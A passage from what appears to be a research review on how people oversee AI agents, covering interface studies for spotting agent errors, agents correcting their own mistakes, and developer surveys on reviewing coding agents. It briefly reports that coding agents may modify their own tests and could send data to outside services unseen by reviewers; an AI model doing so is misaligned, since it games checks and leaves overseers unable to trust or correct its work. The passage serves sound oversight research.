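The second study compared three ways of summarising finished tasks. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, which they also liked least, and the most with a summary that set out what the task required. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. But a sensible plan can fail at one small step, which an overview can hide. Leaving out the process was not a solution, because people also felt lost when a summary showed too little of it.

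For the third study, the researchers designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it (a standardised effect of 0.65), but their accuracy was about the same (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough, and the study could have missed a moderate gain in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is still a concern, because a confident person has less reason to check again.

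Another study got better results with a diagram. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, built a tool that turns an agent's finished run into a graph, with boxes for operations and lines for the data passing between them. Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed runs with and without the graph. Some runs contained an error by the agent, and others had gone wrong because of the user's prompt.

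People understood the runs better and detected more errors with the graph. They looked at how the agent had done the task instead of checking only the output, which didn't show some errors. For example, a list of suitable job applicants may look fine even if the agent never opened some CVs. But Wu and colleagues found that people succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence, so the graph seems to have worked best as a guide to what to check.

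This result doesn't necessarily contradict the flowchart's poor results, because the two studies used different tasks and comparisons, and people could interact with Wu and colleagues' graph. A diagram may help people find errors if it leads them to the evidence, but may reassure them if it only summarises a plausible process.

### Errors that an agent corrects itself

An error in an agent's trace is also weaker evidence of a bad result than it may seem, because the agent may later correct it. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 runs by agents that browsed the web, edited documents or worked across several applications. They found 1,403 errors, and the agents later corrected 725 of them (52%). In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed the mistake at the next step and returned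 to the airline's website three steps later.

The correction rate was 55% in the set that covered desktop applications and 33% in a separate set of web tasks, though different models ran the two sets. In 172 cases, the agent resolved the error without any clear sign of having noticed it.

A person who stopped an agent at every error would therefore often interrupt a run that was about to recover. But if they waited until the end, errors could build up and become harder to undo. Studies in which people look for a planted error do not test how well people decide when to step in, because they measure whether people notice that something is wrong, not whether they can tell which errors the agent will leave uncorrected.

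### Developers reviewing code

Programmers have more experience than most people checking an agent's work, and they can run the code to see whether it does what they want. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observed developers using a coding agent. The developers usually watched it work. After 75% of its responses, they read its explanations or the list of code changes, and they preferred the list. Only 11% of their prompts asked the agent to explain changes it had made.

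Larger volumes of code make this kind of review difficult. In a survey of about 200 developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) asked how they review agents' code and what they find hard:

| Response | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Compare the output with the requirements | 63% |
| Inspect the changes to the code | 56% |
| Try to understand the approach behind the changes | 53% |
| Rely on automated tests or similar checks | 38% |
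| Find large changes, or changes to several files, hard to review | 55% |
| Find it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code | 51% |
| Agree that line-by-line review cannot keep up | 69% |
| Log or audit the agent's actions | 20% |

These are developers' own accounts, so they do not show how many errors developers miss. But they suggest that most developers judge an agent by the code it produces and seldom keep a systematic record of how the agent produced it. This is reasonable if the code reveals every problem, but riskier if the agent has done something that leaves no trace there, such as sending data to an outside service. Tests are not a complete safeguard either, because coding agents may modify their own tests, as *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out.

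Few studies measure whether people understand the agents they review. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) described human studies of coding agents as "emerging but sparse", and much of the later work measures habits, opinions, speed or errors found. *AgentGUI* (2026) is a partial exception. It asked eight people 14 or 15 questions about each of two finished runs, covering what the agent had done, how long it took and what it produced. These questions test whether people can find facts in a record, and someone could answer all of them without knowing what the agent would do on another task or whether its decisions were sound.

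*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* also cites an experiment by Balepur and others (2026) in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but reduced their understanding of the resulting code. When people later had to extend the code without the agent, they lost most of their initial advantage.
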